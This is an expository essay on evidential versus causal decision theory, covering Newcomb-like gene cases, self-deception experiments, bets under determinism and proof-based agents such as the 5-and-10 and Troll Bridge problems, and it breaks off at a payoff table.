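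Yudkowsky used the soda to argue that EDT gives inconsistent advice over time. Before drinking, a follower of EDT would want to commit to vanilla, because the commitment is no evidence about which soda they will later be assigned. Committing to vanilla is worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate $500,000. After drinking, they would choose chocolate. The essay replies that if all the earlier participants had committed in advance and the correlation had still held, EDT would recommend committing to chocolate. That is true, but in a randomised trial the correlation would be a very unlikely coincidence, because the experimenters assign the soda after the commitment and without knowing about it. With a gene the correlation could survive, because a person has the gene before making any commitment and it might affect which one they make.

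The same applies to Omega's record in the original Newcomb's problem. A commenter on Caspar42's post said that if Omega had only been predicting people's impulsive choices, a person who had thought it through should take both boxes. For the record to justify taking one box, Omega's predictions would have to be accurate whatever decision theory people used.

### The cold-water experiment

Psychologists have looked for people who choose an action because it would be a good sign. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water until they couldn't bear it any longer. According to the Stanford University News Service, the students believed the experiment was about how rapid temperature changes affect heart rate after exercise.

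The students then heard that people have one of two types of heart, and that exercise affects tolerance of cold differently in each. Some heard that a rise in tolerance indicated the healthier type, and others heard that a fall did. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, add that the students saw charts of the lifespans associated with each type. The students then rode an exercise bicycle for a minute and put their arm back in the water.

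Most of the students changed how long they held out in the direction they had been told was healthy. Because that meant longer for some students and shorter for others, the exercise alone can't explain the result. Nothing they did in the water could change their hearts, so they were behaving like someone who avoids cigarettes to escape a lesion.

Most also denied having tried to change their tolerance. The few who admitted it were less confident that the diagnosis was valid. Tversky thought the denial was essential, since people can't take comfort from a test result they know they arranged. The experiment had only 38 students, so this comparison rests on very few people, but the difference is what one would expect from screening off. The students who admitted trying knew why they had held out for a longer or shorter time, so they had little to learn from the result, like the patient who gave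 a false address.

Quattrone and Tversky believed that many of the students who denied trying knew, at some level, that they had tried. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that the experiment doesn't show this. The students wanted a healthy heart and thought a change in tolerance would be a sign of one. This could have led them to try for the change without believing, even unconsciously, that they were trying. Mele agrees with Quattrone and Tversky that it may have helped that people don't usually think of pain thresholds as something they control.

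The disagreement matters for the tickle defence. If Mele is right, the students' motive affected what they did without their noticing, just as the two-boxing gene might. They would then have had no hidden knowledge of their own effort that they could have uncovered by being more honest.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe such behaviour with a model of "self-signalling". A person has a hidden trait θ, such as their type of heart, and picks an action x, such as how long to stay in the water. The total utility of the action is:

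u(x, θ) + λ × Σ v(θ) × P(θ given x)

Here u is the ordinary pleasure or discomfort of the action, v is how good or bad it would feel to discover each possible value of the trait, and λ is the weight the person gives to such discoveries. If λ is zero, only the cold matters. As λ grows, the person will put up with more discomfort for a better sign about the trait.

The second term resembles the formula for EDT, but in the model good news is pleasant in itself. Feeling reassured is an effect of staying in the water, so even a follower of CDT could count it as a reason to stay in. The cold-water experiment therefore doesn't show that people follow EDT. A person who takes one box in the genetic problem, by contrast, is supposed to care about the million, and their feelings don't affect whether it is in the box.

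In the model, people who are aware of what they are doing get less comfort from it, though they may not stop. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested this in a study where people repeatedly judged their own performance in a categorisation task. These judgments couldn't affect how well they did. Financial incentives changed how much people deceived themselves, and moderate self-deceivers were the most confident.

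Quattrone and Tversky ran a second experiment, with 315 undergraduates, on a choice closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. Each student read one of two theories about which voters decide an election's margin of victory. A single student's vote had the same effect on the result in both theories, but one theory let students imagine that if they voted, other people who thought like them would vote too. More of the students who read that theory said they would vote. Their choice was evidence about people who reasoned similarly. A logical decision theorist might accept that as a reason to vote, but would have no such reason to stay longer in cold water.

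### Do people treat their own choices as interventions?

Hagmayer and Sloman reported four experiments in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009). In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure of a situation and not on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. If people generally acted for the sake of good signs, they would attend to correlations and ignore causes. In the other two experiments, participants treated choosing an action much as they treated an intervention from outside. This matters because, as Sloman and Hagmayer had explained in *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (2006), an event that someone has brought about by intervening is no longer a sign of its normal causes.

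People who think about their choices this way would take both boxes in the genetic problem, and would chew gum. This could still fit with the cold-water experiment if, as Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer suggested in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, people sometimes intervene but then view what they did as a mere observation. The researchers proposed that this is possible only when a situation is imprecise enough for either description to seem reasonable, and tested the idea in four experiments in which participants tracked dots.

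*Effort denial in self-deception*, a later pain study, comes close to repeating the cold-water result, but with skin rather than hearts, and supports a similar explanation. Women changed how much pain they tolerated when the change would be a good sign for the future quality of their skin, but their reports of how hard they had tried went in the opposite direction. The researchers think people divide their belief between two explanations of an action, that they chose it freely or that something outside their control produced it, and can then shift towards whichever suits them.

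A person can be unsure whether they kept their arm in the water for an extra ten seconds on purpose, but anyone who takes one box knows they are leaving $1,000 behind. Someone who takes one box with the gene in mind is therefore more like the students who admitted trying. If those students were right to distrust their results, it may seem that the one-boxer should also distrust their choice as evidence about the gene.

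The comparison holds only if the gene has no influence on deliberate choices. The students had reason to distrust a deliberate change because the test was supposed to measure how much cold their bodies could stand, and trying to change the result interfered with the measurement. If the healthier type of heart had also made people more likely to cheat on the test, admitting to cheating would itself have been good news. The two-boxing gene might work this way, since Caspar42's story links it to choices people make after thinking about the problem.

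Some philosophers think that a deliberating person shouldn't treat their own choice as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi held that while people are still deciding, they have no degrees of belief about which option they will choose. If he is right, EDT's formula can't be applied, because calculating the probability of a state given an act requires dividing by the probability of the act.

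James Joyce disagrees. He thinks people can assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating, but needn't base them on earlier evidence about what they will do, because a decision is itself new evidence. A woman who learns that 90% of people with her family history take both boxes can still decide to take one, and then be confident that she will. This explains why she needn't rely on the statistics to predict her act, but leaves open whether she can also disregard the statistics about her gene, since she may be one of the carriers who decide on one box or one of the many one-boxers who never had the gene.

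## What should someone choose if their makeup settles the choice?

With most of the genes discussed so far, a carrier can still be an exception to the correlation. Suppose instead that a carrier would have to break a law of nature to take one box. If determinism is true, every choice is like this, because the past and the laws together settle it. Arif Ahmed has used determinism to construct bets that cause more trouble for causal decision theory (CDT) than Newcomb's problem does.

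### Betting on the past

The chooser in *Causal Decision Theory is false* is a woman named Suzie, who accepts "soft determinism". She thinks that she is free to take either of two bets, and also that at every past time there was already a cause that would lead her to take whichever bet she does take. The bets depend on a proposition P, which says that yesterday's state of the world, combined with the actual laws of nature, implies that she takes Bet 2. In Kment's version, the payoffs are:

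| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better in both columns. Suzie can't influence yesterday or the laws, so CDT gives P the same probability p whichever bet she takes:

- U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

CDT therefore recommends Bet 1 at every value of p. But if determinism is true, P is true exactly when Suzie takes Bet 2, so everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts only these two outcomes and recommends Bet 2. Kment agrees with Ahmed that this is the right answer, because taking Bet 1 is like betting that you are not making that very bet.

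CDT's argument for Bet 1 is the same dominance argument that supports two-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, though, a predictor who is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong, so all four outcomes are possible. Even if the predictor has never been wrong, a two-boxer can say that the next player might be the first exception. Suzie can't say this, because she knows before choosing that nobody could win $10 on Bet 1 or lose $10 on Bet 2 without breaking a law of nature. Bet 1's $9 advantage comes from comparing each possible outcome with an impossible one.

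The possible gain can be much larger than the possible loss. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) imagine that Simone is 99% sure of some fact H about the past. A bet on H wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if H is false. She also knows that H and the laws together imply that she won't bet. CDT values betting at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, even though losing $10 is the only possible outcome of betting. Some causal theorists would have Simone become less sure of H as she leans towards betting. Even then she ends up indifferent between betting and refusing, which Sandgren and Williamson still regard as a mistake.

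A follower of CDT can defend taking Bet 1 by appealing to Lewis's tiny miracle. If Suzie had taken Bet 2 instead, a law would have failed just before her choice, and she would have lost $10. So Bet 1 saved her $9. But it saved her that money only by comparison with a world that has different laws.

Someone who dislikes miracles could say instead that the laws would have held and the past would have been slightly different. This gives the right answer about Suzie, but Kment shows that a small change to the bet brings the problem back. He rewrites P so that it is about the laws, with yesterday's actual state built into its definition. If the laws stay the same in every case Suzie imagines, so does the truth of the new proposition, and CDT again recommends the losing bet.

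In Ahmed's second example, you firmly believe a deterministic theory, want only to say something true, and must either affirm the theory or deny it. On Lewis's account of conditionals, CDT never ranks affirming above denying. Suppose the theory is true and you affirm it. Had you denied it, a miracle would have made the theory false and your denial true. Williamson and Sandgren (2021) point out in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that CDT would recommend denying Newtonian physics to people however confident they were that it was true.

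Toby Solomon describes the difficulty more generally in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem* (2019). The combination "Suzie takes Bet 1 and P is true" is impossible, so it has no sensible value. But the reasoning behind two-boxing gives it a positive probability, which leaves the expected value of Bet 1 undefined. Solomon finds three ways out for causal theorists, all of them costly:

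- They can always assume that nothing has settled the choice, whatever the evidence.
- They can stop insisting on two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem.
- They can let impossible outcomes count, and accept the wrong answers in Ahmed's cases.

### Is there anything left to decide?

The first way out resembles the common complaint that advice is pointless when the past has already settled someone's choice. If Suzie is going to take Bet 1, she will take it whatever any theory recommends.

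Deliberation can still matter when a person's makeup settles their choice, as a deterministic chess program illustrates. The program's code and the position on the board settle its next move, but it still has to look ahead and compare the available moves, because that search is how the code and the position settle the move. If a programmer deleted the search because the move was already settled, the program would probably play a worse one. During the search, the program examines many moves it will never make. They are open to it only in the sense that it hasn't yet rejected them, but that is enough for it to choose well. A person's deliberation can work in the same way, and the advice they have heard can be part of what settles their choice.

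This answer works better for the whole past than for a gene. The whole past includes any advice the chooser has received, so different advice might have led to a different choice. A gene that settles the choice by itself must produce the same choice whatever its carrier hears. The carrier's deliberation might still matter if the gene works by making one argument convincing to her, but no adviser could change her choice.

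The causal theorist Jordan Howard Sobel made the complaint more precise by arguing that in such cases the chooser can't consistently think that both options are open. Sandgren and Williamson reply that if determinism were true, this would be true of every choice, so a determinist could never decide anything.

James Joyce avoids this result by making it depend on how we describe the problem. When you decide whether to carry an umbrella, you can consider only whether it will rain and leave out whether the laws settle what you will do, so you face a real decision. In Ahmed's bets you can't leave this out, because the money depends on it. Joyce thinks that if the past and the laws have settled the choice, you couldn't have done better, and decision theory offers no guidance. On his view, you should therefore evaluate the bets as if your choice is still open, which makes Bet 1 better.

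Kment tests this approach with a bet on determinism itself:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against determinism | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

Suppose you are almost certain that determinism is true. On Joyce's reasoning, you should ignore the first column and bet against determinism for the sake of $1. This seems plainly wrong, since you expect to lose a million dollars.

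Choices that the past only partly settles cause another problem. Sandgren and Williamson give an example with three options, exactly one of which the past has ruled out, though you don't know which. The first option pays $100 if the past has ruled it out, and otherwise nothing. Each of the other two pays $10 if it is possible to take it. Two options always remain, so this is a real decision even by Joyce's standards. If you think the past has probably ruled out the first option, then under CDT you should take it because of a $100 prize that nobody can win. Joyce's reply provides no way to leave out the impossible prize while keeping the rest of the decision.

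In the gene case, the result of Joyce's approach seems to depend on whether someone is certain that the gene settles their choice. If they are certain, they aren't facing a decision, so the theory gives no recommendation. If they think there is a small chance that the choice is open, they should consider only that possibility and take both boxes.

### Crossing out impossible outcomes

Sandgren and Williamson want to keep CDT and remove the impossible outcomes before doing its sums. Their "selective" version of the theory has three steps:

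1. For each act, cross out any state in which you could perform the act only by breaking a law of nature.
2. Increase the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Work out the act's expected value from what is left.

Suzie disregards winning $10 on Bet 1 and losing $10 on Bet 2, so she compares losing $1 on Bet 1 with gaining $1 on Bet 2. Simone likewise disregards winning the car. Sandgren and Williamson accept that "if I bet, I would win a car" may be true, but they call it irrelevant to her decision, because acting on it would be like hoping to change the laws. They deny that this is EDT in disguise, since Simone ignores the car because trying to win it is futile, not because betting would be a bad sign.

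The first step requires you to know which outcomes would break a law. An ordinary determinist believes that the past has ruled out either one-boxing or two-boxing, but doesn't know which combinations of choice and forecast are ruled out. So in the usual Newcomb's problem, they cross out no outcomes and take both boxes.

The case is different when a gene settles the choice by law. The chooser knows that a carrier who took one box would break a law, as would a non-carrier who took both. If she excludes these cases, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so this version of CDT recommends one-boxing. *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2022) accepts that the selective theory deals with Ahmed's examples, but doubts that it can support two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. The theory seems unable to support it in the gene case.

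Sandgren and Williamson leave open how sure the chooser must be that an outcome would break a law before excluding it. They consider requiring certainty, high confidence or knowledge. Someone who was 99% sure that the gene settles the choice would take both boxes if certainty were required, but could take one if high confidence were enough. Sandgren and Williamson also leave open whether to exclude outcomes that God has ruled out. If we did, Calvin's devout believers would have a reason for their devotion after all, since nobody could be devout without being saved.

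### Asking only what is compatible with the past

Kment thinks CDT goes wrong earlier, by having us ask what an act would cause. Suppose you and Mary each have a button, and pressing either one will make the world better tomorrow. Mary is certain to press hers later today. If you press yours first, you will cause the improvement, but that is no reason to press it, because the world will improve either way. In Kment's view, causes matter to a decision because we can use them to identify the facts our choice doesn't affect. We should hold those facts fixed and ask which option is best given them.

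The past and the laws of nature are among the facts the choice doesn't affect, and they may be compatible with only one of the options. Kment's rule is therefore to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all of these facts. For Suzie, Bet 1 is compatible with the past only if P is false, so it is worth −$1, while Bet 2 is worth $1.

He shows that the rule combines the two standard theories:

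U(A) = w × (EDT value of A if the past settles the choice) + (1 − w) × (CDT value of A if it does not)

Here w is the probability that the past and the laws settle the choice, given that they are compatible with A. If the gene settles the choice, w is 1, and the rule recommends taking one box for the same reason EDT does.

The rule also recommends one box when the gene matches the choice imperfectly. Suppose it matches 99% of the time, half of all people carry it, and a choice that the past has settled is equally likely to be one box or both. The value of each option then depends on how likely the chooser thinks it is that the past, as a whole, settles what she does:

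| Chance that the past settles the choice | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1% | $502,462 | $498,538 |
| 10% | $525,789 | $475,211 |
| 50% | $663,333 | $337,667 |
| 100% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The break-even point is about 0.2%, so under Kment's rule anyone who gives determinism even a 1 in 400 chance should take one box. Few people could honestly claim to give it a lower chance, so in practice the rule would require nearly everyone to take one box in the gene case. For the same reason, it would require a convinced determinist to follow EDT about the smoking lesion and give up a harmless pleasure, unless the craving had already revealed the lesion. Sandgren and Williamson's theory avoids this, because the determinist doesn't know of any particular outcome that would break a law.

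Kment's rule doesn't always agree with EDT. In one of his examples, you must affirm or deny a deterministic theory, and you know that one of three hypotheses is true:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Compatible with affirming? | Compatible with denying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory is true, and the past settles that you deny it | 60% | No | Yes |
| The theory is true, and the past settles that you affirm it | 10% | Yes | No |
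| The theory is false, and nothing settles your choice | 30% | Yes | Yes |

You are 70% sure that the theory is true. The possibilities compatible with affirming it have a total probability of 40%, and the affirmation is true in only 10 of those 40 points, or a quarter. The possibilities compatible with denying it have a total probability of 90%, and the denial is true in 30 of those 90 points, or a third. Under Kment's rule, you should therefore deny the theory, whereas under EDT you should affirm it. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but others may see it as a smaller version of Ahmed's original problem.

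The rule also has a sudden jump like the one between a 99.9% correlation and a perfect one. Kment recommends two boxes if the past gives each person a 99.99% chance of choosing as they do, which leaves both options compatible with it, but one box if the past settles the choice completely. He accepts the jump because supposing an act rules out some of the possible pasts only when the past settles the choice.

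Kment's main objection to the selective theory uses a coin tossed yesterday that had a 60% chance of landing tails. Bet 1 wins if P is true or the coin landed heads. Bet 2 wins if P is true and the coin landed tails. Taking Bet 1 rules out P, so it wins only on heads and has a 40% chance of winning. Taking Bet 2 guarantees P, so it wins on tails and has a 60% chance. But winning and losing are both lawful with either bet, so on Kment's reading the selective theory discards no outcome and favours Bet 1.

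### Elga's proof

Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021) turns Ahmed's examples into a proof that covers far more than the standard version of CDT. Elga begins with two questions. If you care only about speaking the truth and are confident that a deterministic theory is true, must you say "yes" when asked whether it is? And must you take two boxes when two-boxing causally dominates? Causal theorists usually want to answer "yes" to both.

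Let D be a deterministic theory in which you are confident. Let H be the proposition that the world began in one of the states from which D implies that you raise your hand now. In Problem 1, you bet on D by raising your hand or against D by keeping it down, and the prize is the same for either bet. Problem 2 is a Newcomb problem. You get a large prize m if H is true, whatever you do, and a small extra prize t if you keep your hand down.

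To compare the acts, a theory has to suppose each one and assign probabilities to the possible states:

| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because H and D together imply that you raise your hand, and D without H implies that you keep it down. The proof is then short:

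1. In Problem 1, raising your hand wins with probability a, and keeping it down wins with probability d + f. To favour raising it, we need a > d + f.
2. In Problem 2, to favour keeping your hand down, we need m(a + b) < md + t.
3. A two-boxer wants this to hold however small t is compared with m, so a + b can't be greater than d.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give d + f < d − b, and so b + f < 0.
5. Probabilities can't be negative, so no set of probabilities gives both answers.

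(With prizes of exactly $1,000,000 and $1,000, the conclusion is only that b + f is less than 0.001. The contradiction depends on recommending two boxes at all stakes.)

Suppose you are 90% sure of D. If supposing an act doesn't change that probability, a and e are both 0.9. H then has a probability of at least 0.9 if you raise your hand and at most 0.1 if you don't, which makes one-boxing look far better. If supposing an act instead doesn't change the probability of H, a + b equals d. Then a can't be greater than d, and betting on the theory you favour never looks better than betting against it. So we can't keep both the laws and the past fixed.

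EDT avoids this problem because it lets the probability of H change with the act, and it answers "no" to the second question. Elga concludes in the published version of *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022) that causal theorists must either answer "no" to one of the questions or give up theories that evaluate acts by supposing that they are performed.

### Do the prizes change the probabilities?

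Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts the algebra but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof uses the same probabilities in both problems, but Fusco argues that learning the prizes can change how likely you think you are to perform each act. This changes your view of what a predictor would have predicted, or what the laws would have implied.

In one of her examples, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very accurate predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he foresaw that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he foresaw that she would go. At first she is 75% sure that she will stay. Under CDT, staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75, so she leans further towards staying and becomes surer that the money is in Hoboken. In a second problem, another predictor has paid $20 into her bank account if he foresaw that she would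 stay, and she will get $5 in Secaucus if she goes. Going is $5 better whatever he foresaw, so she becomes surer that she will go.

The woman starts both problems with the same probabilities, but by the time she acts, her probabilities in one problem differ from those in the other. So CDT reasonably recommends a different act in each, even though no single set of final probabilities would justify both acts.

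What if she faces both problems at once? The payoffs then add up to a new problem:

| | Predictors foresaw Hoboken | Predictors foresaw Secaucus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $30 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $25 | $20 |

Neither option dominates, so a commitment to two-boxing doesn't settle her choice. Fusco says the same holds when someone faces Elga's two problems together, unless the small extra prize is worth more than the bet on the theory.

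This shows that the same starting point can lead to different choices, but it seems incomplete as an answer to Elga. If H is about the distant past, and supposing either act doesn't change H's probability, then a + b equals d at both the beginning and the end of deliberation, whatever the probability of H has become. The bet on D can then at best tie with the bet against it. To get the right answer to Problem 1, Fusco would have to keep the laws fixed there and the past fixed in Problem 2, and a change in probabilities doesn't explain why the method of supposing should change too. She deliberately commits to very little about how supposing works.

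Her approach doesn't help with Suzie's bets either, if supposing a bet doesn't change the probability of P. Bet 1 then stays $9 ahead however confident Suzie becomes about what she will do. Likewise, in the gene case, a chooser becomes surer that she is a carrier as she leans towards two boxes, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead.

Fusco does assume that a person can raise their confidence in either option at will, and she doubts that someone who can't do this is really making a decision. If a gene stopped its carriers from ever becoming confident that they would take one box, this assumption might not hold for them.

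### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow tries to maintain that if you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have failed and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Determinism seems to make these two claims incompatible.

Schwarz explains the method in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. Suppose you could have bet that the laws sometimes fail, but didn't. Let B be 1 if you bet, M be 1 if there is a miracle, and W be 1 if you win. The causal model has one equation:

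W := B × M

In fact, B and M are both 0. To find out what would have happened if you had bet, we change B to 1 and leave M at 0. W is still 0, so you would have lost, and no miracle would have occurred. In a second model, with a variable C for the actual initial conditions, you would likewise have lost a bet that those conditions were different.

Gallow never combines the two models, because the variables in a model must be able to take any combination of values, and B, M and C can't. The actual laws and initial conditions together imply that you don't bet. The theory therefore implies that if you had bet, the laws would have held, and that if you had bet, the initial conditions would have been the same, but it doesn't determine whether both would have been true together.

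One of Schwarz's eleven objections is about bets. On Gallow's theory, you should accept a bet that pays $1 if the laws hold and loses $1 if they don't. You should also accept a bet with the same stakes on the initial conditions being the actual ones. But if someone offers a single deal with the combined payoffs, the theory has no model for it and so gives no recommendation. Gallow answered in the comments that good bets don't always combine into a good bet. A bet that pays $1 if a coin doesn't land heads may be worth 50 cents, and so may one that pays $1 if it doesn't land tails, but a bet that it will land neither way is worthless. Gallow's point holds for bets that pay only if two things both happen, but Schwarz's deal adds up two sets of payoffs, so the coin example doesn't seem to answer his objection.

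Another objection is that the theory seemed to imply that a past event would never have happened if you had bet that it hadn't. Gallow traced this to a simplification in the paper and proposed restoring a stricter condition from earlier work. Schwarz found the condition strange because it requires a model to be correct in imagined worlds with a different causal structure as well as in ours.

In the genetic problem's causal graph, intervening on the choice does not change the gene, so Gallow's method supports taking both boxes.

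In their second paper, Williamson and Sandgren also blame the conditionals, not CDT. As Kment reports it, one of their suggestions is to imagine the different act while keeping both the laws and the past fixed, even if no possible world fits that description. This solves the problem of affirming a theory, but Kment points out that it gets Suzie's bets wrong unless we also cross out impossible outcomes. In the gene case, we would imagine a carrier who takes one box, finds it empty and breaks no law, which again favours taking both.

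McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, begins from the same forced choice between broken laws and a different past, and looks to context for a solution. The idea is attractive because people do keep different things fixed in different conversations. Someone who asks whether to affirm a physical theory would naturally keep the laws fixed, and someone who asks about the boxes would keep the past fixed. But a gene that settles the choice by law seems to belong in both conversations. Taking both boxes is better if we keep the chooser's DNA fixed, and taking one is better if we keep fixed the law that connects DNA to choices. These are much the same two readings that Horgan found in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who appeals to context still has to explain which reading should guide the chooser.

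### The advice about the gene

The theories divide over a case that can't happen, in which a carrier takes one box.

| Approach | Treatment of a carrier who takes one box | Advice when the gene settles the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CDT | Counts the case, and imagines a miracle | Both boxes |
| Joyce | Considers it only if the choice might be open | Both boxes, or none if the chooser is certain |
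| Fusco | Counts it, but lets its probability change during deliberation | Both boxes |
| Gallow | Changes the choice and leaves the gene alone | Both boxes |
| Sandgren and Williamson | Crosses it out, because it would break a law | One box |
| Kment | Leaves it out, because the act isn't compatible with the past | One box |
| EDT | Gives it a probability of zero | One box |

The theories that recommend one box treat it as the better choice because only people without the gene can choose it. None of these theories includes the claim that the choice affects the gene, and Kment's argument starts from the premise that it doesn't.

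If the gene settles the choice by itself, this advice can't make anyone richer, just as the gurus couldn't raise the children's average winnings in the coin-flip story. But if the whole past settles the choice, the advice may help settle it as part of that past, so teaching Suzie to take Bet 2 could win her the dollar.

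## Can a program safely act on what its own action implies?

Suzie knows that the past and the laws settle her bet, but she can't work out how. A computer program could be in a better position, because its makeup is its source code, which a programmer can give it in full. The program can then try to prove what follows from its taking each action, as it would prove a theorem of arithmetic. Such programs are a good test of the premise that one should choose the act whose implied facts are best.

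### Choosing by proof

The basic design is a program that looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I do a, I get u" and takes the action with the best proven result. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a precise version as one way of formalising updateless decision theory (UDT). The program has a description of its own code and its surroundings, and a list of outcomes from best to worst. It works like this:

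1. Start with the best outcome on the list.
2. For each available action, check whether there is a proof that taking it leads to that outcome.
3. If there is, take that action.
4. If no action has such a proof, move to the next outcome and check again.

Nobody could run this program, because it would have to determine whether a proof exists, with no limit on the proof's length. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of a good choice, not as a practical method.

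Functional decision theory (FDT) needs someone to draw arrows in a graph from a chooser's procedure to whatever depends on it. A program can search for proofs of these dependencies instead. For example, if a predictor runs a copy of the program's code, even one in another programming language, there may be a proof that the copy gives the same answer as the original.

In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an honest researcher has the program's original code and a computer virus. Once released, the virus would cost the researcher and the program $150 million each unless the program paid the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only after becoming confident, from the code, that the program would pay. The program first looks for a policy that provably leads to the best outcome, losing nothing. It finds no such proof for paying, but it can prove that refusing leads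 to that outcome, because the researcher would foresee the refusal. It therefore refuses, and the researcher does not release the virus.

The same search would recommend one box in the genetic problem if the program's premises included a perfect match between gene and choice, because $1,000,000 for taking one box would then be the best result it could prove. The search doesn't distinguish a copy of the program's reasoning from a gene that is merely correlated with the choice, since either one lets it prove what payoff follows from the choice.

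### Taking $5 when $10 is available

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows that choosing by proof can fail in a very easy decision. An agent that cares only about money can take either $5 or $10. It knows its own code and knows that it will get whatever it takes.

This simpler agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find none.

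The trouble comes from this statement, which we can call P:

*If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0.*

Both halves are material conditionals, so the second half is true if the agent doesn't take the $10. Now suppose that there is a proof of P:

1. The agent finds a proof with x greater than y, and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true too.

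So if P is provable, it is true. This doesn't yet show that P is provable, and Löb's theorem supplies the missing step.

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. It is about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about their own proofs. We might expect such a system to be able to prove, of any statement, "if there is a proof of this, it is true". That seems to say only that the system's proofs are reliable. Löb showed that the system can prove this only about statements that it can already prove. Writing □P for "P is provable", the theorem is:

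□(□P → P) → □P

The three steps above use only the code of the agent and its surroundings, so the agent's system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* explains the fault more simply by noting that the agent's instruction is equivalent to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". A proof that it will take the $5 is enough to prove P. A proof of P is also enough to prove that it will take the $5, because the agent already knows that taking $10 pays $10, while P says it pays a different amount, and both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the $10.

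Finding a proof doesn't usually make a statement true, but a participant in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* notes that it does here, because the agent acts on the proof. A commenter on the genetic problem had argued that a proof of a program's decision would predict the decision without constraining it, but this agent makes its decision because of the proof.

P is true of an agent that takes the $5, so the agent hasn't made a logical mistake. But "if I take $10, I get $10" is also true of it, so the premise about implied facts gives no usable answer for an action the agent provably won't take. A rule for choosing by implication must specify which implied facts count.

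### Attempts to repair the agent

Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that searches for proofs about what its actions lead to, shortest first. It takes the $10 in the simple problem because the ordinary proof that $10 pays $10 is very short. But suppose we replace the agent's surroundings with a program that behaves the same way and is much harder to analyse. The ordinary proof gets longer, while the misleading one hardly does, because it can bypass the complicated part. The agent may then find the misleading proof first.

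Adding some uncertainty often doesn't help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the $5 and $10 problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case. If the agent is uncertain about its own action, it avoids dividing by a probability of zero, but its comparison of the actions may still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to go badly because it expects to be malfunctioning if it goes that way, so it can choose left without having learned anything about the paths themselves.

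Another approach is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it can see what happens. This gives it real evidence about random actions, but sometimes being willing to take an action has different consequences from taking it at random. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but the interviewer would reject the agent if its code showed a settled willingness to steal.

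*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that random exploration has a counterpart for agents that use proofs, known as the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it must take that action immediately. As long as its logic is consistent, meaning that it can't prove a contradiction, the agent can then never prove in advance that it won't take an action, which blocks the misleading proof about the $10.

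Soares and Fallenstein's program gets the same protection from the order of its search. If it could prove that it wouldn't take the $5, it could also prove the empty conditional "if I take $5, I get $10". That would be a proof of the best possible result for taking the $5, so the program would take it. Doing so would contradict the first proof, so a consistent system can't prove that the program won't take the $5, and the program takes the $10.

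But the protection works only when the program is evaluating its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein apply the search to another program that always outputs "Low", where "High" is worth 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. One can prove that this program never outputs "Medium", and therefore also that if it outputs "Medium", it gets 3. The search may then pick "Medium" as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that implication is the right way to work out what would have happened if a program had acted differently.

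### The troll under the bridge

A harder problem shows a drawback the chicken rule can have. Abram Demski describes it in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. (*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier, abstract example without the troll.) An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, a "dumb reason" means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent can instead take a worse but safe route through a stream.

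| | Logic consistent | Logic inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | +10 | −10 |
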